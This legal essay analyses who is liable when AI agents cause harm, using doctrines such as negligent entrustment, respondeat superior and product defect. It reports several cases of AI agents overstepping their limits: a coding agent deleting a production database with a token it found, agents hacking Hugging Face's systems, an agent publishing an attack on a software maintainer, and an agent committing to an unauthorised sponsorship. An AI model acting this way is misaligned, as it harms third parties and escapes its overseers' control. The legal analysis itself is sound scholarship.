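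Knowing that a product is dangerous in general isn't enough either. After another customer's mistaken deletion on 13 April, Railway had reason to re-examine its deletion command. That would help a claim for negligence or a defective product, but Railway learned nothing about PocketOS from the incident.

A pending case against OpenAI shows what more specific knowledge might look like. On 9 April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued the company in San Francisco over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), drafted by her lawyers at Edelson PC, lists negligent entrustment as the first of six counts. It alleges that the man used the chatbot to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues, and that his harassment grew into death threats.

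According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that this user was dangerous in three ways:

- In August 2025, its automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. OpenAI rejected his appeal the same day, then restored the account the next day.
- The man sent OpenAI's safety team several disordered emails, one of which linked to a report that named Doe and gave her a behavioural score.
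- On 13 November, Doe wrote to OpenAI, identified him as her stalker and asked the company to ban him. An employee called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more.

Doe's lawyers also cite OpenAI's public admissions that GPT-4o, the model involved, had been too agreeable and sometimes failed to recognise delusion. They use these admissions mainly to attack the model's design. The entrustment count relies on what OpenAI knew about one man and on its power to suspend his account.

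These are allegations, and the first warning is open to dispute. OpenAI emailed the user that it had deactivated his account by mistake, so it may argue that the review cleared him. Doe argues in the complaint that the email withdrew the penalty but not the finding behind it. Her message to OpenAI is better evidence, because she described the harm and named the person causing it. Her lawyers had not seen the user's chat logs when they wrote the complaint and were relying on documents he had sent her.

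In the only known ruling, four days after the lawsuit began, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on 8 April. A temporary order like this protects a claimant while the case continues but does not decide whether OpenAI is liable. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported from the hearing that OpenAI also argued that blocking the man could affect his right to free speech. A vendor facing entrustment claims would have to weigh a stranger's complaint against a customer's interest in keeping the service.

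OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Doe's lawyers can more easily argue that OpenAI had knowledge, because she had written to the company.

Doe's case concerns a chatbot, not permissions. A man read what the model wrote and chose to send it, whereas at PocketOS the software itself sent the harmful command. Doe also claims mainly for emotional distress and damage to her reputation, which section 390 does not cover unless a court reads it generously. But if she wins on the first count, vendors of AI agents will have to take complaints about particular customers seriously. If two outside companies tell a vendor that the same customer has repeatedly let an agent act on their systems with every check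 turned off, a third victim could make much the same claim as Doe.

### Entrusting an agent to an employee

Negligent entrustment fits best when an employer gives an AI agent to an untrained employee. The employee is a person, and the employer controls the tool and usually knows something about the employee's abilities. The Restatement's comments mention a recipient who "lacks the training and experience necessary" to use the thing safely.

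Suppose a company lets a new bookkeeper use an agent that can send payments. The bookkeeper has twice approved transfers without reading them, and his manager knows. The agent then prepares a payment from a client's account to the wrong person, the bookkeeper approves it, and the client loses the money. The client could argue that the company should have trained the bookkeeper or required a second approval before letting him use the agent again. If the loss is purely financial, the client would also have to show why the company should be liable even though section 390 is limited to physical harm.

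In this version, it is harder to show that the employee's incompetence caused the harm, because an agent chooses many of its own steps, whereas a car goes where the driver steers it. If the bookkeeper had asked for a routine report and the agent had sent money without showing him anything, his poor training would have made no difference. He might not have been negligent, and under California's rule the employer would then have no share of fault for entrusting the agent to him.

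PocketOS doesn't fit this pattern on the known facts. Neither Crane nor Railway has described an untrained employee misusing the agent. A claimant would need to learn who was operating the agent, what training that person had, and whether better training would have led them to remove the token or stop the command.

### Proving what the defendant knew

Each version depends on the defendant's knowledge. A system card is most useful against the developer that wrote it. Anthropic, for example, could not deny knowing about the "overly agentic behavior" recorded in its card for Claude Opus 4.6. A deployer that never read the card would have little reason to know of the behavior under section 390, but under section 308 a claimant could argue that a business should check an agent's known faults before running it where it can reach live passwords. Even then, the card's general finding about overreach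 is weaker evidence than a record of the same model misusing credentials.

Published incidents can put a whole industry on notice. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. His agent allegedly got him one by breaking into the booking software and taking another person out of the class. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), discussing English negligence law, suggests that claims against users may become more relevant as people learn about the dangers of agents. The PocketOS deletion is also public, so a deployer that left a similar token where a coding agent could use it six months later would find it harder to plead ignorance than PocketOS does.

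A claimant can often use an incident report to prove notice even if the report would be inadmissible to prove what happened. American courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. A report offered only to prove that the defendant had a warning is not hearsay. The claimant still has to connect the report to the defendant, and judges usually want the earlier incident to resemble the later one. Similarity may be hard to show when the earlier agent ran on a different model or had different tools.

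The deployer's logs are usually the best evidence. Suppose an agent finds a token from another project and tries to restart a live server, but a developer stops it. The log records the same agent on the same machine doing much the same thing that later causes the damage. This matches the Restatement's example of a person who has already misused the thing. Some entries will be ambiguous, though, and a log proves actual knowledge only if someone read it. If nobody did, the claimant must show that a reasonable company would have reviewed it.

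A company's internal rules can also prove that it understood a danger. K-Mart had a policy against selling guns to intoxicated people, which the Florida judges treated as a sign that the company recognised the risk. But they left in place a lower court's order for a new trial, which that court had granted because the jury was wrongly told that breaking the policy was evidence of negligence. Under the same approach, a deployer's rule against account-wide tokens could help prove that the deployer knew they were dangerous, but not that it was careless.

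Using records in this way could lead deployers to stop recording near misses. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of liability may similarly discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The "should know" standard reduces the benefit of not keeping records, because a company can be liable for what a reasonable check would have revealed. But the claimant still has to prove what the check would have revealed, which may be impossible if the company kept no logs.

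### Negligent hiring and supervision

A claimant may have a stronger case against the deployer under the law on hiring and supervising workers. An employer can be liable for carelessly choosing an unsuitable person for a job, or for failing to train and supervise them. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies both ideas to AI agents. It argues that the deployer should take reasonable care in choosing an agent and its tasks, and then supervise it as closely as the job requires. If the agent hands part of the work to other agents, Gabison and Xian would usually treat the deployer's failure to control that choice as negligent supervision.

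These claims fit better because they cover the whole working arrangement. A court wouldn't have to decide whether a token is a chattel or whether leaving it in a file counts as supplying it. It could consider the agent's access alongside its approval settings, the instructions it received and how often anyone checked its work.

In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution to a project. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the operator had reportedly let the agent find bugs, submit code and write a blog with very little instruction, and had not read the post before it went online. It is much easier to say that the operator should have reviewed posts about real people, or made the agent ask before publishing them, than to call the blog a dangerous object that the operator entrusted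 to the agent.

The comparison with a worker is still imperfect. Gabison and Xian accept that an agency relationship requires both sides to agree to it, which current AI agents cannot truly do. In many states, a claim for negligent hiring or supervision also requires a wrong by the employee, so the AI agent's lack of legal personality is again a problem. Section 213 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, a companion summary of the law on acting through others, offers a way around this by making people liable for negligently using "improper persons or instrumentalities" in risky work. An instrumentality can be a tool, so the AI agent would not have to count as an employee.

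PocketOS's choice of agent may be the weaker part of a claim against it, because Cursor and Claude Opus 4.6 were commercial products built for coding and the job was in a test environment. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests holding agents made for a particular field to a higher standard than general-purpose agents working in that field. If courts agreed, deployers would have more reason to trust specialist agents, although the higher standard could leave that market to smaller companies with less reliable products. A claim based on supervision looks more promising, because it covers the token in the file and any decision to turn off approval prompts.

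### When the employer accepts responsibility for its employee

In California and many other states, an employer can remove a negligent entrustment claim from a case by admitting vicarious liability. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employee's negligence even if the employer itself was careful.

The California case began when Karen Tagliaferri passed a truck driven by Jose Carcamo on a highway and pulled back in front of it without signalling. Her car hit the truck, flew over the divider and struck Dawn Diaz's vehicle. Diaz sued both drivers and Carcamo's employer, Sugar Transport. She argued that the company should never have hired Carcamo, who had been in two earlier accidents. The only former employer to reply to its enquiry had given him a very negative evaluation. Sugar Transport offered to accept liability for any negligence by Carcamo, but the trial judge still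 let the jury hear the hiring claim.

The jury awarded more than $17.5 million for economic losses and $5 million for noneconomic harm, such as pain. It put 45% of the fault on Tagliaferri, 35% on Sugar Transport for its own negligence, and 20% on Carcamo. The Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. It held that once an employer accepts vicarious liability, the verdict form should not list the employer, which pays only the share assigned to its employee. The court thought it unfair to give the employer a second share for letting a bad driver drive, and described its approach as the majority rule in the United States.

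The second column below shows the result if a new jury kept the same ratio between the two drivers, an assumption made only for illustration.

| | Original verdict | Employer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tagliaferri | 45% | 69% |
| Carcamo | 20% | 31% |
| Sugar Transport's own negligence | 35% | Not listed |
| Sugar Transport's total share | 55% | 31% |
| Its part of the $5 million | $2.75 million | About $1.54 million |

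A real jury might assign more of the missing 35% to Carcamo, since he would be the only person on Sugar Transport's side listed on the verdict form. The judges expected his share to stay below 55%, partly because the first jury had given Tagliaferri more than twice as much of the blame as Carcamo. The change matters most for noneconomic damages, because each defendant in California pays only its own percentage of them. Diaz could still collect all her economic losses from either side, and the percentages would then help determine what the defendants owed each other.

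In a case about an AI agent, this rule could shift fault from a deployer to its vendors. Suppose an employee carelessly approves a destructive command and the deployer accepts responsibility for that mistake. The jury would not assign the deployer a separate share of fault for giving the agent to someone untrained. It would divide the fault among only the employee, the agent-software vendor, and the service vendor, so the vendors' percentages would probably rise.

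The rule also keeps damaging evidence from the jury. In an earlier California case, the court excluded a driver's 37 traffic violations, including a manslaughter conviction, because his employer had already accepted responsibility for him. A deployer could similarly try to exclude an employee's history of approving dangerous commands. Rudorfer and Vespermann (2025) write in *Dodging Diaz* that defendants still use the rule to remove claims about their own negligence, though the two lawyers describe a case in which they avoided it. The parties in *CRST, Inc. v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County*, another truck-crash case, disputed whether the rule also applies when the claimant seeks punitive damages.

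The California judges left room for claims that don't depend on the employee's carelessness, such as a claim that the employer provided a defective vehicle. A company that puts an account-wide token on every developer's machine has arguably done something similar, because even a careful employee would be working with a dangerous setup. If the rental companies proved that PocketOS did this, PocketOS would probably still appear on the verdict form even if it accepted responsibility for an employee's mistake.

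## Whether the agent's own act is charged to the deployer

A deployer that chose a suitable agent, limited its access and supervised it may still face a claim for what the agent did. Employers regularly face such claims under respondeat superior, the rule that makes them liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of the job. Sugar Transport offered to accept this vicarious liability for its driver. Lawyers call this imputed fault, because the law charges one party with another's wrong. If courts applied the same rule to AI agents, the rental companies could recover from PocketOS without proving that it was careless to leave the token in the file.

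### Employees and contractors

Respondeat superior covers only acts within the scope of employment. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, employees act within that scope when they do assigned work or anything else under the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue a course of their own that isn't meant to serve the employer at all. California courts use a broader test, asking whether the act was so unusual or startling that it would be unfair to treat the loss as a cost of the employer's business.

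Disobedience alone doesn't take an employee outside the scope of employment. A driver who breaks the company's speed rule to deliver a parcel on time is still delivering the parcel, so the company is liable for the crash. By the same reasoning, PocketOS could not avoid liability just because the agent broke the project's written rules.

Courts call a small departure from the job a detour and a complete one a frolic. Both terms come from *Joel v. Morison*, an 1834 English case about a cart that knocked down a pedestrian. An employer is still liable for an accident during a detour, such as a driver's coffee stop between deliveries, but usually not for one during a frolic, such as taking the van to another city for the weekend.

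The rule also doesn't normally cover independent contractors. Courts distinguish contractors from employees using the control test, under which a worker is an employee if the hirer controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done as well as its result. A restaurant can tell its cook how to cook. A homeowner who hires an electrician only says where the new socket should go, and if the electrician's bad wiring burns down the house next door, the neighbour normally has to sue the electrician. The homeowner is still liable for their own carelessness, such as hiring someone they knew to be incompetent, and courts make further exceptions for unusually dangerous work.

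### Why these rules are only analogies

Respondeat superior makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong. An AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong, so the rule meets the same obstacle as negligent entrustment. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would avoid this obstacle, but applying that standard here would extend the rule.

Scope of employment also fits poorly, because it depends partly on what the employee was trying to do. An employee on a frolic is pursuing private business. PocketOS's agent did its job disastrously, but nothing in the record suggests that it had a purpose of its own.

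The contractor rule has a different problem when the contractor is software. Excusing the hirer is tolerable for the neighbour whose house burned down because the electrician is a person or a business that can be sued, often with insurance. If the hirer of software is excused, nobody is left to pay for the harm unless the court holds someone else liable.

The usual reasons for respondeat superior apply fairly well to deployers, though. An employer profits from the work, can take steps to prevent accidents, and can insure against them or build their cost into its prices. The same is true of a business that replaces a bookkeeper with an AI agent. It would be odd if a client could recover for the bookkeeper's mistake but not for the same mistake by the agent.

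Employment is one part of agency law, the rules on people who act for others. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. AI agents don't fit that definition. In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong when people delegate work to AI, including problems of information, authority, loyalty and further delegation.

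Kolt's main example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open which sites the agent may use, when it should ask for consent and whether it can pass work to other agents. People who hire human agents deal with such gaps through incentives, monitoring and the threat of legal action. Kolt argues that these may not work on AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at great speed and scale. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so monitoring would have had to stop the command before it ran. Limits set in advance, such as token scopes, are therefore more important to a deployer than they would be with a human worker.

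### Yao's three kinds of interaction

*Acting with AI* is the most detailed attempt to apply these doctrines to AI agents. In it, Yao builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared plans. For Bratman, when two people cooperate, each intends that they act together, their smaller plans are compatible, they adjust to each other and stay committed, and both know all this. Yao argues that AI agents behave as if they cooperated in this way, without claiming that they do. Users therefore trust the agents and check them less, and harm can follow when an agent's steps no longer match what the user had in mind.

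Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction: pure tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift. Joint planning has two versions, depending on whether the person or the AI system sets the direction.

| Interaction | Yao's example | Doctrine applied | Who would usually be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: a person directs every step | A calculator or a search query | Product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective |
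| Joint planning: a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps | An agent that bought a sponsorship | Control test for contractors | Whoever left the agent without suitable limits |
| Joint planning: the AI system advises and a person acts | Lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional, or the developer if the interface hid the uncertainty |
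| Autonomous drift: the agent replaces the goal | A companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm | Frolic and detour | The developer, under strict product liability |

One incident can involve several kinds of interaction, so Yao would have courts classify the particular step that did the harm. The evidence would be the interaction log, a timed record of instructions, tool calls, approvals and changes to the system. A court would ask four questions about it:

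1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible, legally significant or harmful to outsiders?

If the step served the user's goal but the user had not authorised it, Yao applies the contractor rule. If no chain connects the step to the goal, or the agent pursued a new goal that it never proposed to the user, the step counts as a frolic. The agent should have asked before taking a high-risk step, but the risk does not settle the classification.

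This test replaces an employee's intentions with something a court can look up, which is better than asking what an agent "wanted". But it depends heavily on the log, which a likely defendant usually controls. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep proper records, or make that party disprove the claim.

### The Davos sponsorship and the attack on a maintainer

In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to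 attend.

Yao classifies the sponsorship as joint planning, because buying one is a recognisable way to get into Davos. Heyneman chose the goal and the agent chose how to reach it, so he resembles the homeowner who hired an electrician. Yao thinks a general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment. The developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if it let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step. But if Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to pay or sign contracts, he might share the fault.

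This seems fair between Heyneman and the company that sold him the agent. It is less obviously fair to the businessman, who didn't choose the agent and may have thought he had a deal. Agency law protects such people through apparent authority, which can bind a person to an unauthorised promise if their own conduct gave the other side good reason to think the agent could make it. Whether Heyneman's conduct did so would depend on what the businessman saw, such as whether the messages came from Heyneman's own email account.

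Yao also analyses the agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its code was rejected. Yao treats the operator's broad initial instructions as joint planning and the agent's turn to a personal attack as a move towards drift. Publishing the post without review raised the joint-planning issue again, because the agent took a legally significant step without asking. Yao would make the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy it knowingly granted and whether it ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer could bear the main liability if the system allowed such posts without requiring specific permissions or review.

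Dividing the incident into stages doesn't help much here. A defamation claim depends on publication, because a draft that nobody else reads harms no one's reputation, and the operator had allowed the agent to publish. Shifting the blame to the developer might also leave the maintainer with nobody to sue. The agent reportedly ran on a setup like OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that people host themselves, so there may be no seller to hold strictly liable.

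### When the deployer also gave the access

In the PocketOS case, two of the four questions have fairly clear answers. Someone gave the agent a job in the staging environment, and by Crane's account the agent deleted the volume while trying to fix a problem blocking that job. That suggests joint planning, so the contractor rule would apply. The deletion was certainly high-risk, although nobody has disclosed whether a user confirmed it.

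Whether the deletion was permitted is harder to decide. The token allowed it, but nobody at PocketOS is known to have given the token to the agent. The deletion was permitted if a court looks at what the token could do, and unauthorised if it looks at what PocketOS meant the agent to do. Yao's sorting rule assigns unauthorised steps to the contractor category but does not cover a harmful step that served the goal and that the permissions allowed, which will often be the situation when permissions are excessive.

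Yao assigns liability to "the developer or deployer who constructed the agent's unconstrained capability space", meaning the range of things the agent was able to do, and not to the user who merely gave an instruction. PocketOS was both deployer and user. As the user it could point to a modest instruction, but as the deployer it had left a powerful token within the agent's reach. The contractor analogy therefore protects PocketOS much less than it protects Heyneman, who had no known part in deciding how the agent's tools worked.

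Ordinary contractor law leads to a similar result. In *McKown v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), the Supreme Court of California held that a store could be liable for providing unsafe equipment that contributed to the injury of a contractor's employee. The rental companies were outsiders, not workers, but the same reasoning applies. A hirer who supplies something dangerous has itself been careless and can't use the contractor's independence as an excuse.

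The control test may not favour the deployer, because it counts the right to control the work even if the hirer never used it. A business can tell an AI agent how to do each step, require approval, read its log and stop it at any moment, which is more power than most employers have over their staff. But Cursor warned that written rules for the model were only suggestions, so much of this power may be theoretical. Control over access is more dependable, because an agent cannot use a token it cannot reach, and PocketOS decided where its token was kept.

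Relying on the breadth of the instruction also has an awkward result. Someone who carefully lists the steps is more exposed if one of them goes wrong than someone who just types "fix this", because specifying the method makes them look like an employer rather than a contractor's customer. The same happens with human contractors, but they are themselves liable for choosing bad methods. Yao has to transfer that liability to the developer or vendor. Contractor law does not do this by itself, so the transfer needs a separate justification, such as a defective design.

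Calling the deletion a frolic would not clear PocketOS either. A frolic ends the employer's liability for the employee's wrong, but the employer is still liable for its own careless supervision. The rental companies could make the same negligence claim over the token however the deletion was classified.

### The agent as the deployer's instrument

A simpler view is that software has no legal existence of its own, so whatever an AI agent does is the act of whoever is using it. Railway's systems followed this rule, treating any request with a valid token as PocketOS's own. The law already supports part of this view. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes AI as property under current law and notes that Idaho and Utah have statutes denying it personhood.

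They compare the problem with Roman law, under which slaves had no legal personality but could do business with a fund called a *peculium*. If a slave made a deal on the master's orders, the master was fully liable. If the deal only related to managing the fund, the master was liable up to the fund's value. Liability therefore varied with how much the master had authorised. A similar rule for AI agents might cap Heyneman's liability at the spending limit he had set. It would be harder to apply to PocketOS, because the Roman rule dealt with business debts and a token has no spending limit.

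Mukherjee and Chang don't think existing rules can simply hold the user responsible for everything an agent does. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The request was lawful and general, and the user may have had no practical way to supervise the copying. Mukherjee and Chang propose examining how the agent pursued goals, predicted results and applied safeguards, and using that evidence to trace responsibility to the people who shaped the agent. This could help a court find out who disabled a safeguard, but it gives the court no way to weigh that decision against a vendor's poor design.

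People who use tools are generally liable for using them carelessly, but a driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail is usually not liable for the crash. Under the instrument view, a careful deployer can make the same argument about an AI agent. Respondeat superior would be stricter, since it makes the employer pay even when the employer did nothing wrong. The earlier work Kolt cites includes an article by Lior on respondeat superior as an analogy for AI and one by Mihailis Diamantis that proposes a "labor model" of corporate liability.

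Whether the agent's act is charged to PocketOS should depend on who is suing. The rental companies had no say over the agent, while PocketOS chose it and benefited from its work, so there is a good case for letting them recover from PocketOS even if it was careful. The case for charging the act to PocketOS is much weaker when PocketOS sues Cursor. Courts normally impute an employee's negligence to the employer whether the employer is suing or being sued. Applying that rule to an AI agent would reduce PocketOS's recovery and let Cursor treat a failure of its own product as its customer's fault. Between these two companies, a court should count only each company's own decisions, such as where PocketOS left the token and how Cursor designed its guardrails.

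### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), "it shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

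The section does not make anyone liable, so the plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable and present evidence that others were at fault.

If the rental companies sued PocketOS under California law, PocketOS could not defend itself by saying that the agent deleted the database on its own. It could still argue that the agent's use of an unrelated token was unforeseeable. The two arguments rely on nearly the same facts, so courts will have to decide when a foreseeability argument merely restates the banned defence.

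Arguing that the agent was on a frolic would be riskier. Under Yao's approach, drift releases the user because the agent abandoned the user's goal, which sounds very much like saying that it acted autonomously. A deployer might reply that it is only denying that respondeat superior applies to software. The section doesn't clearly forbid that, because a defendant who denies part of the plaintiff's claim is not raising a defence in the strict sense.

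The section bars both developers and users from blaming the AI, but it does not divide the loss between them. Yao also observes that the law leaves this allocation open. A service vendor may fall outside the section. On the known facts, Railway neither developed nor used the agent that deleted the database, so the section would not stop it from blaming a "rogue customer AI". But to reduce its share of the damages, Railway would still need to show that a person or company was at fault.

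### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

Two lawsuits in San Francisco concern OpenAI's responsibility for its own AI agents. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST is not seeking damages but wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST says it can sue because the hack forced it to divert staff and money.

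LASST relies on section 1714.46 and, Bot Mutiny reports, argues that OpenAI is responsible because it is "both the developer and deployer" of the AI. That conclusion goes further than the section, which removes a defence but doesn't prove the claim. LASST's main allegation is a breach of California's anti-hacking law, which covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer, or causes access to it, without permission. Section 1714.46 does not establish that OpenAI acted knowingly.

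Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges knowledge in two ways. One allegation is that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face. The other is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. The first would require a court to attribute a mental state to software and then attribute that state to the company. The second is more conventional, since companies already answer for what their employees know, but LASST would have to prove what those people knew or deliberately ignored. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

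California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not section 1714.46. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) and the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) don't mention the section either. The state needs the section less than LASST does, because it accuses OpenAI of its own failures. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

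Bonta wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

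OpenAI developed the models and ran the agents, so neither court has to divide fault between a developer and a deployer. That issue would arise if another company had run the same models with its own settings and credentials. Section 1714.46 would then stop both companies from blaming the AI, and each would have strong reason to blame the other.

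## What model developers and tool vendors owe

PocketOS's three suppliers each controlled a different safeguard. Anthropic controlled the model's tendency to use whatever access it finds, Cursor controlled the approval prompts, and Railway controlled the token scopes and the undo period. A claimant could accuse any of them of negligence, but to add a product defect claim, they would first have to persuade the court that software is a product.

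### Whether software is a product

Product liability law developed around physical goods. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* defines a product as tangible personal property, but it also includes other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them similarly. Courts traditionally treated software as a service, although McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe a shift away from that view in cases about AI.

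The best-known AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her son's suicide, and the judge let her product claims proceed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check could therefore support a product claim, but the content of a conversation could not. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

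Other courts have disagreed about whether apps and websites are products. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 decision by a Missouri appeals court that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product, and a 2023 decision by a California state judge that social media platforms are not. In March 2025, the federal judge handling a large group of social media cases looked at how the disputed features functioned and did not require them to be tangible, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

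The question is still open for the leading chatbots. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in a group of pending cases. Google argued in May 2026 that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Both are defendants' arguments, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that courts have not adopted a general theory of duty or defect for generative AI.

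A claim about a deletion command avoids one difficulty in the chatbot cases, because deleting a database does not express an idea. But Railway rents out storage and computing power, which sounds more like a service than a product. A claimant would do better to treat the token menu and the deletion endpoint as separate features than to call the whole cloud host a product. If that failed, the claimant could still sue for negligence over the same design choices.

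### The deletion endpoint

Under the Restatement's risk-utility test, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. California makes it easier for claimants. Under the jury instruction Ramakrishnan quotes, the claimant only has to prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers the severity and likelihood of the harm, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design.

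Railway's endpoint does badly on this test because the company already had a safer design in its dashboard, which gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. Abdelwahab explained that customers' automated scripts relied on commands taking effect at once. A delay also means storing unwanted data for two more days, and some customers need sensitive data deleted immediately. But Railway could have made the delay standard and offered instant deletion as a separate command with its own confirmation.

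The vendor's calculation differs from the deployer's because the vendor's design affects every customer. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a host's 100,000 customers mistakenly delete a total of eight live volumes a year through the API, losing $20,000 each time. Delaying deletions would save three-quarters of that data and cost the host $25,000 a year.

| | Expected loss avoided per year | Cost of the precaution |
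|---|---|---|
| The host adds a delay for everyone | $120,000 | $25,000 |
| One average customer builds an equivalent safeguard | $1.20 | Perhaps an hour's work |

In this example, the host is careless if it does nothing, but an average customer could reasonably ignore the risk. A customer that lets an agent work near powerful tokens faces a higher risk than average and has more reason to act.

Railway's documentation described the deletion as permanent, but that is only a partial defense. Under the Restatement's comments, a seller should choose a safer design over a warning when it can reasonably remove the danger and the warning would leave much of it in place. The documentation also didn't protect the rental companies, which had no reason to read it.

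### The token menu

The menu that led customers to the broadest token is harder to attack as a design defect. Even the narrowest token could probably have deleted PocketOS's database, so making it the default would probably not have prevented the deletion. The claimant would have to propose a token limited by action, such as one that can change web addresses but not delete storage. Railway already let outside apps request individual permissions through OAuth, so such a token was feasible, but sorting every API command into permissions would take much more work than rearranging a menu.

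A failure-to-warn claim fits better. A product is defective for lack of a warning if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence made the product not reasonably safe. Railway could have added a warning beside the button, at almost no cost, that the token could delete every database in the account.

The claimant must also show that a warning would have changed the outcome. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if anyone there had known its scope. Some courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, because it is hard to prove what someone would have done. Railway could reply that sellers need not warn about obvious dangers and that a software founder knows tokens are powerful. The danger is obvious for tokens in general, but it is less obvious that a token created to manage web addresses can also erase a database.

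### Using the later repair as evidence

Rule 407 generally stops a claimant from using Railway's later repair to prove negligence or a defect. The rule exists partly to encourage repairs and partly because a repair is weak evidence of an earlier defect, since the company may have learned from the accident.

The rule covers only changes made after the claimant's injury, so the customer who lost a whole project in June could use the delay Railway announced in April as evidence that a delay was practical. Many federal courts also distinguish a repair from a company's account of what went wrong, so Abdelwahab's concession that the token menu was unclear might be admissible even when the new delay is not.

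California's state courts are more generous to claimants. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California allowed evidence of later repairs in strict product liability cases. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep a jury from hearing about a repair. If PocketOS brought a strict liability claim in a California state court, the jury might therefore hear about Railway's new delay. A federal court would normally apply Rule 407 to the same claim.

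### Cursor's approval prompts

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that agents are defective because they lack adequate guardrails, do not require human approval for high-stakes actions, or were not tested for foreseeable misuse. Cursor required approval for terminal commands by default, so a claimant would have to find a more specific fault. It might be that the agent could read a file containing a token without asking, or that one setting switched off every check, including those for destructive commands.

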